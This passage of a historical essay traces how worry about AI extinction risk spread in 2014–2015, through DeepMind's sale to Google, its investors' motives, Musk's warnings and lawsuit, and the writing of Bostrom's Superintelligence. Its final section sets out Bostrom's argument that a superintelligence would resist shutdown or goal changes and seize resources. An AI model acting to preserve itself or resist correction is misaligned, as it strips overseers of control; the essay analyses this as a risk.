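The agreement seems to have gone further than outsiders knew. Hodson's sources described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which London barristers drew up and both companies signed in the year before the sale. They said it would give the board, rather than Google's management, control of any AGI DeepMind built. One source said all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. These details are uncertain, because the sources were anonymous and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement. People reading the news in 2014 learned only that a board was planned and had to guess why.

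Journalists looking for a reason found one in a 2011 interview with Legg on the LessWrong forum. He said there that human extinction would probably happen eventually and that technology would likely play a part. Among the technologies that might cause it, he called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", as the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?* recounts. Hardly anyone outside the forum had reason to notice this until one of the world's largest companies bought Legg's firm and apparently accepted a safety condition to get it.

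The result was a Huffington Post article, *Google's New A.I. Ethics Board Might Save Humanity From Extinction* (Bosker, 2014), published on 29 January 2014, two days after Google confirmed the purchase. It appeared almost three months before the Hawking article and about half a year before *Superintelligence*. Bosker suggested that Legg's fears might have motivated the board and outlined guidelines for it. A week later, in the Forbes article *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on a board. They pointed out that Google had bought seven robotics companies in December alone, including one with American military contracts, and wondered whether it was building something like Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. They also allowed that Google might only want to improve its search engine.

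People already worried about AI welcomed the attention. A LessWrong post, *Huffington Post article on DeepMind-requested AI ethics*, called the Huffington Post probably the most prominent publication ever to link to the forum, and a commenter added that a blog connected to the New York Times had linked to Legg's interview too. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that its researcher Stuart Armstrong had praised the board in the media. Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, told supporters in a newsletter that the purchase and the rumoured board were the previous month's big AI news.

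This is good evidence that the sale got AI risk into the news, though not because of the price alone. Google's size made the purchase a story, but readers learned about the risk of extinction from AI because of the ethics board and an interview Legg had given three years earlier. Without the board, business reporters would have had little reason to look for that interview.

Even with the board, much of the coverage was about other things. *As artificial intelligence grows, so do ethical concerns* (2014), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, discusses a newspaper article on the subject. The blogger had expected the article to be about machines in revolt and was pleasantly surprised that it was about how people might use AI, for example in drones that decide whom to kill. Even Armstrong, who worked at an institute founded to study threats to humanity, talked about job losses and mass surveillance.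 Some researchers were irritated by the board. One told a technology news site that it was self-aggrandising, since AI was a very long way from needing ethical supervision.

Hassabis was more careful when discussing the board. In an interview quoted by 9to5Google, he said DeepMind was still only playing Atari games, "but we are on the first rungs of the ladder".

### The price as a signal

Money could have caused alarm in two ways, which need separate tests. First, outsiders may have taken the price as evidence that the technology was important. Someone who could not tell whether a program that plays Breakout matters might reason that Google's experts could, and that Google would not have paid so much unless they expected a great deal from it.

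People did reason this way in January 2014. The Conversation's *What does Google want with DeepMind?* took the £400 million price and Facebook's reported interest as signs that DeepMind was worth backing, which is a judgement about business. *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* explained the purchase as a way for Google to predict whether customers wanted hockey scores or new boots before they asked. To infer a risk from AI, a reader also had to conclude that Google expected machines to match human abilities in general, and the price is weak evidence for that. Deep learning already worked well on images and sound, which was enough to make it valuable to a search company. Competition for scarce experts also raises what companies pay for them, whatever they are working on.

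Braun, a specialist, inwardly swore at the $500 million price, then decided it was probably justified because so few people had mastered these methods and Google was getting about 50 of them at once. He thought the Atari demonstration was technically impressive but close to what others had already published, and that it was a "long shot" to say DeepMind had got nearer than anyone else to solving AI. He had also seen earlier companies, such as WhizBang! Labs and BIOwulf, hire many brilliant researchers and let them work on whatever was interesting. He recalled that such companies often closed within a few years.

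So anyone who took the price as a sign that human-level AI was near was probably misreading it. The price could still have set off the worry, because a mistaken belief can frighten people as much as a correct one. But then there should be some record of people saying that the price frightened them, and the articles that dwell on it in those first weeks are mostly about competition, talent and products. The Hawking article did mention an "IT arms race", which suggests that Hawking and his co-authors had noticed the spending, though it was one item in a longer argument.

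### The fear of a single owner

The purchase could also have set off the alarm by making people fear what Google would do. On this view, the worry was that one company, which already held an enormous amount of the world's data, was gathering a large share of the people who knew how to build learning machines, whether or not it had paid a sensible price for DeepMind.

This fear soon appeared in the coverage. On 28 January, *Google & DeepMind* (2014), a post on a Harvard blog, listed what Google had recently acquired: the futurist Ray Kurzweil, a former head of the American military's research agency, a maker of military robots, a maker of humanoid robots and now DeepMind. The blogger doubted that Google was building a Skynet but thought that so much talent and money, working in private, called for an open debate. The next day MIT Technology Review suggested that it was perhaps time to wonder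 what the first company with a true AI would do with its power. Norvig had told the magazine a month earlier that Google employed between 5% and 50% of the world's leading machine-learning experts. Bengio responded to the worry by saying that industry wanted to apply machine learning to its own tasks, and that this was still far from true AI.

DeepMind's founders apparently shared the concern to some extent. If Hodson's account of the contract is right, they had worked hard to stop Google from taking sole control of any AGI they built.

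But fear of Google is different from fear of AI, and a person can have one without the other. If a company used an obedient AI to dominate everyone else, the danger would be concentrated power, whereas AI risk in the sense used here means that nobody, including the company, can control the machine. Competition connects the two, because companies racing to build the same thing each have a reason to skimp on safety. Legg had made a similar point in 2011, in a passage that the Harvard blogger quoted. He thought awareness of the risks was too low, but feared that if companies or governments began to "secretly panic", they might start an arms race.

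Fear of a single owner probably didn't drive the wave, because the warnings of 2014 and 2015 weren't largely about Google. Hawking and his co-authors asked whether AI could be controlled at all. The open letter called for research and criticised no company. When Musk named DeepMind that November, he complained about how fast AI was progressing, not about who owned it. DeepMind's founders were Google employees by the time they helped organise the Puerto Rico meeting, and people whose main fear was Google would hardly have asked for their help.

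### Thirty years of the New York Times

The articles from early 2014 show what some writers made of the sale, but not whether it changed how much the press wrote about AI. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured coverage in the New York Times. They collected everything the newspaper published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million articles, and picked out the just over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated how closely each paragraph concerned AI and how optimistic it was. They also marked whether it expressed any of a list of hopes and fears, including the fear that people would lose control of powerful AI systems.

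Fast and Horvitz then calculated the share of each year's articles that discussed AI, and the share of those AI articles that expressed each fear. Shares matter because the number of articles the newspaper published varied from year to year, and because a rise in worried articles might only mean there were more AI articles of every kind.

Coverage of AI began to climb steeply in late 2009, about three years before the auction of Hinton's company and four years before the sale of DeepMind, so the hiring race cannot have started the climb. The share of articles discussing AI was more than four times as high in 2016 as in 2009, according to *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, HackerNoon's summary of Fast and Horvitz's study. Fast and Horvitz call the cause unclear, but they note that the climb followed the revival of neural networks and a front-page story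 about a meeting on AI's long-term future at Asilomar in California. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting, which may have made him more likely to remember it.

The figures for fear are less precise. In recent years, the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control was more than three times what it had been in the 1980s, but Fast and Horvitz do not say which year it rose sharply. One example they quote is from 2009. There were only 231 such mentions in thirty years, an average of fewer than eight a year, so a few articles could produce a visible jump.

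Some of the 231 are probably mistakes, too. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if at least one of the three workers had marked it. When they tested this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out were not about that subject. Requiring two votes removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases, so they kept the looser rule. They found a similar rise in fear of losing control in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015, which makes it less likely that the trend is peculiar to one newspaper.

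Even perfect yearly figures couldn't show whether the sale caused the fear, because the sale, the Hawking article, Bostrom's book and Musk's best-known remarks all date from 2014. Monthly figures might separate them, but fewer than eight mentions a year is too few to compare by month. The study shows that optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, including the years of the warnings. *Start-ups* and *doomsday* were both among the subject labels most typical of AI articles in 2010–2015. This fits the idea that money and fear arrived together, although a label needed only two AI articles to qualify.

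### Whether the wave needed the sale

If Hassabis had turned Google down and kept DeepMind independent, as he apparently could have, the Huffington Post and Forbes would not have written about extinction that winter. But Bostrom's book did not depend on the sale. In the same newsletter that reported the purchase, Muehlhauser told readers that they could already pre-order *Superintelligence* and that he had read it three times. The film that gave Hawking and his co-authors an occasion to write was also on its way to cinemas. Two of the main events of the wave's first four months would very probably have gone ahead on about the same dates.

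Without the purchase, warnings about AI might have met with less interest. An editor who had just run stories about Google's mysterious ethics board had a reason to think readers would care about the Hawking article, and the purchase remained a convenient way to introduce the subject long afterwards. In January 2015, Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015) mentioned what Google had paid for DeepMind when introducing the research priorities published after the Puerto Rico meeting. The purchase therefore seems best described as a background condition, although an unusually sudden one. The hiring race is more clearly a background condition, because it went on for about two years and no single hire stands out as the moment when people became afraid.

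Musk's role raises some doubt about this. He brought the warnings much of their publicity and gave most of the money for the grants, so if the sale was what alarmed him, it would count as a trigger, because the wave would have been much smaller without it. He had tried to stop the sale, and Fortune reports that it scared him so much that he decided to start a rival company, now called OpenAI, with the entrepreneur Sam Altman. But they founded OpenAI in December 2015, after the wave was over, and the fear of Google's power that led him to start a rival may not be what led him to warn about AI eighteen months earlier. As an investor in DeepMind, he also didn't need to guess its progress from the sale price.

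## The case that private knowledge set it off: DeepMind's investors

Outsiders knew DeepMind from an obscure preprint and press guesses about its price. An investor like Musk could meet the founders, ask what they were working on and perhaps see a program months before anyone published a paper about it. According to the private-knowledge explanation, this is why some of the loudest warnings came from people with money in the company. On this account, AI progress set off the wave of concern through a few insiders, so it hardly mattered how little the public knew.

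Private knowledge would explain how so much alarm could follow a paper that so few people had read. Musk himself argued this way in his deleted November 2014 comment about direct exposure to DeepMind.

If what the investors saw at DeepMind made them afraid, they should have been fairly relaxed about AI when they invested and grown worried afterwards. If they were already worried when they invested, something else must have worried them.

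### What the investors believed when they invested

DeepMind's first major investor was Peter Thiel, who had co-founded PayPal with Musk and others. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation, describes how Hassabis approached Thiel at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house in 2010. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to get Thiel's attention with chess, which he knew Thiel loved. Thiel and his venture fund soon agreed to invest £1.4 million.

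Thiel backed Yudkowsky (Hagey, 2025), so he had already had every chance to hear the case for worrying about AI. Two years as a DeepMind investor don't seem to have added much to any worry he had. By late 2012 he had decided against investing more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. Those are the reasons of someone thinking about returns. Thiel had access earlier than Musk did, but he played no prominent part in the warnings of 2014.

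Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, had been worried about AI since about 2009, when he came across Yudkowsky's writing and went to meet him. He invested in DeepMind around 2011 and joined its board. His worry came before his investment, which is the reverse of the order the private-knowledge explanation predicts.

That leaves Musk, who invested after a conversation with Hassabis in 2012. Metz and colleagues report that he had not considered this danger before.

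| Investor | First invested | Worried about AI beforehand? | Part in the 2014–2015 wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | 2010 | Unclear, but he funded people who were | Minor |
| Jaan Tallinn | About 2011 | Yes | Co-founded CSER and FLI |
| Elon Musk | 2012 or soon after | Apparently not until Hassabis raised it | Best-known speaker, largest donor |

### Where DeepMind's founders came from

DeepMind found these investors partly through its founders' ties, mainly Legg's, to people who worried about AI. According to millicosm's *Book Review*, a blog post on the same history of the company, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran for people interested in superhuman AI. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel.

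Few people outside that world took the founders' ambition seriously. According to an article republished by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, Hassabis faltered on a San Francisco stage in August 2010 before saying that his subject was building AGI.

According to Metz and colleagues, all three founders had some connection to Yudkowsky and believed understanding the risks made them the right people to build the technology. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, said he saw no contradiction, because the aim was to reduce the dangers rather than to stop or pause the work.

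Musk and Tallinn both owned shares in DeepMind and both warned about AI, but this therefore means less than it seems to. DeepMind's founders had looked for money among people who feared AI and had talked to investors about the danger, so its shareholders would have included an unusual number of such people even if nothing they saw inside the company had affected them. The lab and the warnings have a common origin, and this alone would produce much of the overlap between DeepMind's investors and the people who warned about AI.

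### The 2012 conversation at SpaceX

Musk met Hassabis in 2012 at a conference that Thiel's fund had organised, and Hassabis then visited the SpaceX rocket factory near Los Angeles. Isaacson (2023) describes their conversation in the canteen in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk. Musk explained that he wanted to settle Mars so that human consciousness would survive a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, since machines might become superintelligent and decide to dispose of people. Musk was silent for almost a minute. He decided that Hassabis might be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor it.

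According to Metz and colleagues, Hassabis said that the Mars plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. In *Complaint*, his first lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk (2024) also says that Hassabis stressed the dangers of AI when they talked at the factory, and he dates his own growing concern from that conversation.

Hassabis and Musk both still tell this story even though they later became rivals, which is a good reason to believe it. The story makes both men look good, since it shows Hassabis being candid about the risks of his own work and Musk seeing the danger years before most people, but neither had much reason to flatter the other.

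None of these accounts describes Hassabis showing Musk a program, and he may have had little to show. DeepMind did not publish its Atari results until December 2013, and millicosm dates the choice of Atari as a challenge to about the time of the ImageNet win in October 2012. Musk was struck by an argument that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been making for years and that anyone could have read online.

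Hassabis was also raising money. He had spent a year preparing to talk to Thiel about chess, so he probably also thought about what would interest Musk. Musk was building rockets to escape other dangers, so the idea that AI could follow people to Mars suited him very well. It also made DeepMind sound important. I. J. Good's old idea had become part of a pitch to investors, though Hassabis may well have believed all of it.

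### Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind

A few weeks after the conversation, according to Isaacson, Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, an old friend who ran Google. Musk was a frequent guest at Page's house. He repeatedly raised the dangers of AI in their late-night talks, and Page dismissed his warnings.

Musk may have helped cause the sale that he later tried to prevent. Both reviews of Mallaby's book report that Musk bragged to Page about his investment and so brought DeepMind to Google's attention. Isaacson also writes that Musk told Page about DeepMind, but says he only described the company.

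At the end of 2013, Musk heard that Google was planning to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, another PayPal co-founder, tried to raise the money to buy it themselves. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour on Skype in an upstairs closet trying to talk Hassabis out of the sale. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him. According to *Book review*, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could supply the computing power he wanted, but also because it was doubtful that Musk could raise enough money without Thiel's support.

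The bid is probably the most informative thing Musk did or said about AI in these years. He made it some months before any of his well-known warnings, and people don't usually try to raise hundreds of millions of dollars for appearances. It shows that he took DeepMind very seriously by December 2013. It is less clear that he was afraid, since someone who simply thought AI would be enormously valuable might also have tried to buy the company.

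Mallaby gives a harsh account of Musk in passages quoted in *Book review*. He writes that Musk was still bitter a year later that Hassabis had turned him down, and wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't. Musk also called Hassabis an evil genius because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

If Mallaby is right, some of the alarm of 2014 was resentment. But Hassabis gave Mallaby more than thirty hours of interviews for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), and he had a grievance against Musk. He had invited Musk to a meeting of DeepMind's ethics board in August 2015, and believed that Musk had listened to the company's plans and then used them to set up a competitor. Mallaby also interviewed people who had fallen out with Hassabis, such as Suleyman, so the book doesn't give only Hassabis's side. Still, its account of what Musk did deserves more trust than its account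 of why he did it, because Hassabis's grievance would bias the account of Musk's motives most.

### When Musk and Page quarrelled

The best-known episode in this history is an argument between Musk and Page at Musk's birthday party in California's Napa Valley. Musk said that machines might replace humanity. Page answered that this would only be the next stage of evolution. He called Musk a "specieist", meaning someone biased in favour of his own species, and Musk agreed that he was pro-human.

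If this argument took place in 2013, it came before Google bought DeepMind and before the warnings, and could have contributed to both the bid and Musk's decision to speak out. If it took place in July 2015, it came after the Future of Life Institute announced its grants on July 1, and cannot have caused any part of the wave.

Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, as does Musk in the 2024 complaint. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two people who were there, date it to Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that when Musk testified in court in April 2026, he instead placed it in 2015.

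The complaint adds little support for 2013, because Musk's lawyers seem to have taken this part from Isaacson. They attribute to Musk, in quotation marks, a sentence that Isaacson had written five months earlier as his own summary of Musk's view. Isaacson's order of events is also doubtful elsewhere. He puts the ethics board's only meeting before Musk's conversation with President Barack Obama in May 2015, but Metz and colleagues, relying on three people familiar with the meeting, date it to 14 August.

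Page's behaviour also suggests a later date for his argument with Musk. In 2014 he told the interviewer Charlie Rose that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity (Fortune, 2023), which would be a little surprising if the two had already had a bitter public row. They could have had the same argument at two birthday parties, as friends do repeat their arguments, but the famous version probably took place in 2015.

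Musk could still have known Page's views before the sale, because according to Isaacson they had been disagreeing about AI in private since 2012. The later date therefore rules out one scene as a cause of the wave, but not the disagreement itself.

### Musk's warnings in 2014

For about two years after the talk with Hassabis, Musk gave no prominent public warning about AI. Then he gave four in five months.

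On 17 June 2014, Musk gave an interview on CNBC. Fortune quotes him as mentioning *Terminator*, saying that there were "some scary outcomes" and explaining that he had invested in DeepMind to "keep an eye on what's going on" rather than for profit. He said this almost ten years before he sued anyone, so his lawyers didn't invent the motive. But the interview gives the private-knowledge explanation little support, since Musk was saying that he had invested because AI already worried him.

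On 2 August, in the Twitter message that compared AI with nuclear weapons, he pointed his readers to Bostrom's book, not to a company.

In October Musk spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he suggested that AI might be humanity's "biggest existential threat" (quoted in Leaf, 2017, *Elon Musk Fears A.I*). He also compared developing AI to summoning a demon, the line that newspapers repeated. His point was about control, since the people in such stories are always sure they can control the demon. Hassabis had made the same argument to him in the canteen, in plainer language.

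Musk's deleted comment followed in November on Edge, a website that publishes essays by scientists. It is the only one of the four statements in which he claimed to know something his readers didn't. He wrote that progress was close to exponential and that something seriously dangerous might happen within five years, or ten at most. He also acknowledged that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and were working on safety.

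The comment is the best evidence for the private-knowledge explanation, and it deserves some weight. Musk wrote it while the events were still going on, and he had invested in DeepMind, the company he named. He had no need to mention DeepMind if he only wanted to repeat Bostrom's argument.

But Musk's access was probably out of date when he described the speed of progress at DeepMind. He had lost his stake about ten months earlier, in January, when Google bought out the shareholders and left him with a profit but, as Metz and colleagues put it, "out". He may still have heard more from friends, and he had invested in Vicarious, another AI company, that spring.

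His forecast also suggests that he misjudged whatever he saw. Nothing like the danger he described had happened by 2019. By 2024, the end of his longer range, AI had become far more capable, but this was due to language models based on a design that Google researchers published in 2017, so nobody could have seen them at DeepMind in 2013.

Musk remembered the period differently in court in 2026, testifying that when he tried to warn Obama, "AI was not good enough to seem scary smart" (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He was explaining why the warning had failed, and he may have meant only that AI didn't seem frightening to other people. Still, the remark is an odd description of AI in 2015 if he had been frightened by seeing how good it already was, and makes more sense if he had been frightened by an argument about what it would become.

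### The lawsuit and the founding of OpenAI

Much of the evidence about Musk's motives comes from his 2024 lawsuit over OpenAI, which he co-founded as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015 and left in 2018. He accused Altman and others of turning a charity into a business. Both sides had a reason to tell the story of 2012–2015 in a particular way, because Musk's case was stronger if he had given money out of fear for humanity and distrust of Google, and OpenAI's was stronger if he had wanted to win. The jury had to consider what OpenAI had promised him as a donor, not what had first alarmed him about AI.

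Musk's story changed as the case went on. In the 2024 complaint, his worry about AI begins with a conversation with Hassabis in 2012. *Second Amended Complaint* (Musk, 2025) leaves both that conversation and the quarrel with Page out of its account of how OpenAI began. That account starts at the end of 2013, with Google's plan to buy DeepMind, and in it Musk objects to a "giant, private and rapacious company" holding the technology. On the witness stand in 2026, he said his concerns had crystallised in the 2015 meeting with Page.

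Musk has given three different turning points for the same worry, so his word alone isn't enough to establish which one mattered most. The versions don't strictly contradict one another, since the worry could have begun in 2012, grown in 2013 and crystallised in 2015. Lawyers also leave out whatever a claim doesn't need, which may explain some of the differences.

The 2024 complaint also shows how hindsight and retelling changed the story. To illustrate what Google had bought in 2014, Musk's lawyers described AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, as one of DeepMind's "initial developments", although DeepMind announced it in 2017. The lawyers also wrote that an investor, after meeting Hassabis, had said the best thing he could have done for the human race was to shoot Hassabis. In what looks like the original story, from a 2017 Vanity Fair article partly reprinted by Financial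 Advisor, Thiel said the investor was joking.

The emails in the case are better evidence, because the people involved wrote them before the dispute. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a kind of Manhattan Project for AI. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. On 24 June Altman sent a detailed plan for a laboratory, and Musk agreed to it.

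In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) describes a dinner that July at which Musk, Altman and two future co-founders discussed whether a new laboratory could catch up with DeepMind and stay competitive. Musk and OpenAI agree that fear of Google's lead was a central reason for founding OpenAI.

Musk's quarrel with Larry Page probably didn't start OpenAI, although Musk offered the jury that simpler explanation. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he testified. Page probably insulted him at the party in July 2015, and Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan in June. The quarrel may still have made Musk more determined, and Metz and colleagues report that he called it "the last straw".

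OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's real aim was to beat Google. They cited his demand in 2017 to be chief executive of a proposed for-profit OpenAI, with a majority of the shares and control of the board. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, told Musk in an email that absolute control seemed extremely important to him. This makes it hard to believe that Musk objected to concentrated power as such. It doesn't show that his fear of AI was insincere, because a person can believe both that a technology is dangerous and that he is the right person to control it, much as DeepMind's founders did.

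Earlier evidence also supports the motive Musk claimed. *Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse*, a 2017 Vanity Fair article excerpted by pbokelly (2017), reported that Musk thought it better to reach superhuman AI first and share it than to let a small elite keep it hidden, even if that elite included his friends. As OpenAI's co-chairman, he had a reason to speak well of it, but he did not yet have a lawsuit to win.

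Private knowledge did spread a little through these friendships. Hagey reports that conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress helped lead to OpenAI. In early 2015, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". News from inside DeepMind may therefore have contributed to at least one public warning besides Musk's, though in the same post Altman recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

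### Argument, demonstration or ownership

Three things could have influenced Musk: what Hassabis told him in 2012, something DeepMind showed him later, or the prospect of Google owning the company. The private-knowledge explanation depends on the second, which has the weakest evidence.

The argument clearly mattered, because it came first, both men remember it, and Musk invested soon afterwards. His public warnings also resemble it, since he talked about machines that people cannot control and said little about what any existing program could do.

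A demonstration of DeepMind's Atari program may have added urgency to Musk's worries about AI. He was an investor through 2013, while DeepMind was teaching the program to play, and it would be strange if nobody had told him how the work was going. But the accounts of how he came to worry don't mention a demonstration. They do describe one for Page, who watched the program play and, according to Metz and colleagues, "wanted in". He then tried to buy the company. Whether the program pleased or frightened someone could depend on what they already believed about superintelligence.

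Whatever DeepMind showed its investors in 2013 also didn't stay secret for long. The preprint came out that December, and specialists like Braun saw no great leap in it. Private knowledge could explain the investors' alarm only if they had seen something much more impressive than the preprint, and the *Nature* paper of February 2015 revealed nothing of that kind. DeepMind could have kept other projects secret, but no project from before the sale has come to light that would justify Musk's five-year forecast.

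The prospect of Google owning DeepMind best explains Musk's behaviour at the end of 2013. In his 2024 complaint, Musk traced his alarm about corporate control of AI to Google's move for DeepMind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission*. Hassabis had raised a different concern a year earlier, but Page's attitude connected the two. If Page saw nothing wrong with machines replacing people, his owning the leading AI company would make the original danger worse.

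The sale might also explain why Musk waited until 2014 to warn people about AI. While he held shares in DeepMind, he could watch it from the inside and had a financial reason not to frighten people about it. The sale in January 2014 ended both. This explanation fits the dates well, but Musk did not mention it at the time. In his four warnings of 2014 he did not complain that Google had bought DeepMind, and each warning had a more immediate prompt, such as a new book or an interviewer's question about his investments. Perhaps he was being tactful about a friend's company. By 2015 he was much less reserved in private and held dinners about how to counter Google. In a 2016 email he was still worrying that DeepMind might win.

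The sale of DeepMind cannot have first made Musk afraid of AI, because he was already worried when he tried to prevent it. I think it is somewhat more likely than not that the sale led him to speak in public. The published Atari results probably had little to do with either his fear or his decision to speak.

### What Tallinn's earlier conversion adds

Tallinn is a useful comparison because he read the same argument in Yudkowsky's writing before DeepMind existed. Neural networks had not yet won the ImageNet challenge, no program had learned Atari games from pixels, and AI was an unfashionable subject with few impressive results. The reasoning alone persuaded him, and he later spent a good deal of his money and time on AI risk.

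Tallinn was an unusually receptive reader, a programmer who had made a fortune from software and was free to choose what to do next. Most people who came across the same essays in 2009 presumably lost interest. But a few converts were enough to bring AI risk into the mainstream if they were rich and well connected. Tallinn helped to found two of the four institutes that Hawking and his co-authors named, one of them before the Atari preprint appeared.

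Tallinn's seat on DeepMind's board could have made him more anxious as the work advanced, and it probably helped him bring the company's founders together with people who feared what they were building. DeepMind would then have helped concern about AI risk spread, but its progress would not have been the cause. Tallinn would very likely have supported the institutes anyway.

DeepMind's influence on Musk is harder to judge. Without DeepMind, he would not have had that lunch with Hassabis, and he might have gone on thinking of asteroids and wars as the main reasons to leave Earth. But he knew Thiel, who had been funding Yudkowsky for years, and he was reading Bostrom in the summer of 2014. If Hassabis had never visited the rocket factory, Musk would probably have met the same argument two years later in Bostrom's published book.

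## The case that a book set it off: how and when Superintelligence was written

The simplest explanation of why AI risk went mainstream comes from a book review published on the website Doof Media in November 2015. The reviewer had been telling friends about dangerous AI for ten years and now found that everybody was talking about it. The reviewer thought the only thing that had changed was the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book's ideas were old, and many of them were Yudkowsky's. But Yudkowsky had dropped out of high school and was well known for Harry Potter fan fiction, so critics could laugh at him instead of answering him, which they could not do so easily with Bostrom, an Oxford professor.

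If the reviewer was right, progress in AI mattered much less than it seems to have. Bostrom would still have finished his book in about 2014 if DeepMind had never taught a program to play Breakout, and the public discussion would still have followed. Bostrom wrote in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014) that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough in AI was near. This is good evidence of what he meant to argue, but it doesn't show why he began writing or why so many people bought the book.

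### The chapter that took over

Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s, when he belonged to an online group that hoped technology would abolish disease and death. In his New Yorker profile *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian (2015) quotes an early paper in which Bostrom predicted that people would probably build superior artificial intellects even if nobody could guarantee they were harmless. By 2001 he was writing about machine intelligence as a threat to humanity's future, according to Ough (2025) in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*. He also invented the field's best-known example, an AI that is asked to improve a paperclip factory and goes on to turn the whole Earth into paperclip factories.

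But his institute did not start out studying AI. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's first researchers, recalls that its first major project was an EU-funded one on the ethics of improving human abilities. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. They had discussed the danger from AI for years without making it a core part of their research.

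According to Sandberg, Bostrom began a book in 2009 about existential risks in general, and soon found the chapter on AI "getting out of hand". Khatchadourian also writes that Bostrom was working on this broader book when AI researchers met at Asilomar that year. Bostrom had sketched chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology, but he came to find those problems less compelling as the AI chapter grew. He eventually pasted that chapter into a new file, which became *Superintelligence*.

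An earlier interview suggests that Bostrom started later. In February 2013, Aeon magazine published an essay by Ross Andersen, which the LessWrong post *Well written article on the future of humanity* quotes at length. Andersen wrote that Bostrom had begun assembling notes for the general book "early last year" and, after a few months of writing, had noticed how large the AI chapter was.

| Account | Start of the general book | AI chapter becomes a separate book |
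|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | 2009 | By January 2011, when a draft was in circulation |
| Khatchadourian | By the Asilomar meeting of 2009 | No date |
| Andersen | Early 2012, if he wrote the essay in 2013 | A few months later |
| Ough | Early 2010s | No date |

The 2009 date is much more likely. FHI held a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011, and Sandberg reports that people there received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, which could not have happened if Bostrom only began taking notes a year later. Andersen may have misunderstood him, or Bostrom may have been describing a fresh start. The disagreement matters less because even Andersen's date falls some months before the ImageNet win of October 2012.

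Hassabis spoke at the same conference. DeepMind was only a few months old and had no results to show, so any influence at this stage was probably that of the manuscript on the company. Hassabis already knew Legg and Yudkowsky, who were other sources for the argument. Still, when he warned Musk about superintelligent machines in 2012, he may have been repeating something he had read or heard in Oxford.

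The end of the writing is easier to date than the beginning. The first edition's Library of Congress number begins with 2013, the year the library assigned it. By February 2014 Muehlhauser had read the book three times. So Bostrom did most of the work between 2009 and 2013 and had very little time to react to the Atari preprint, which came out in December 2013.

### What the argument needed from AI

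Bostrom's argument starts from Good's idea of a machine that keeps improving its own design. Bostrom thought such a machine's abilities might rise so fast that no rival could stop it. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (Bostrom calls this the *orthogonality thesis*), so the machine's intelligence would not make it kind. Whatever its final goal, it would probably find it useful to stay in existence, keep its goals unchanged, become more intelligent and acquire resources (the *instrumental convergence thesis*). A superintelligence with badly chosen goals would therefore tend to take control of things people need. Since it would also stop anyone from replacing it or changing its goals, its builders would probably get only one chance to choose them well.

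None of these steps depends on a particular AI result. The orthogonality thesis, for instance, is a claim about what kinds of mind are possible. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, illustrates it with a being as intelligent as Einstein whose only goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard. That goal would be bizarre in a person, but the idea of such a being isn't contradictory, and no experiment on Atari games could show that it was.

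The speed of self-improvement sounds more like something that experiments could settle. Bostrom treats it as a ratio. If $I$ is a system's intelligence, $O$ the effort that goes into improving it, and $R$ the difficulty of improving it (he calls these "optimization power" and "recalcitrance"), then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}.$$

While human programmers supply a steady effort and the difficulty stays the same, intelligence rises by equal amounts each year. Now suppose the machine takes over the work and that its effort is proportional to its intelligence, so that $O = cI$. The equation becomes

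$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{c}{R}\,I,$$

which is exponential growth. If every improvement also makes the next one harder, so that $R$ grows in proportion to $I$ as well, the two effects cancel and intelligence goes back to rising steadily. Nearly everything depends on how $R$ behaves once machines are about as capable as people. Nobody could learn that from an error rate on photographs or a score at Breakout.

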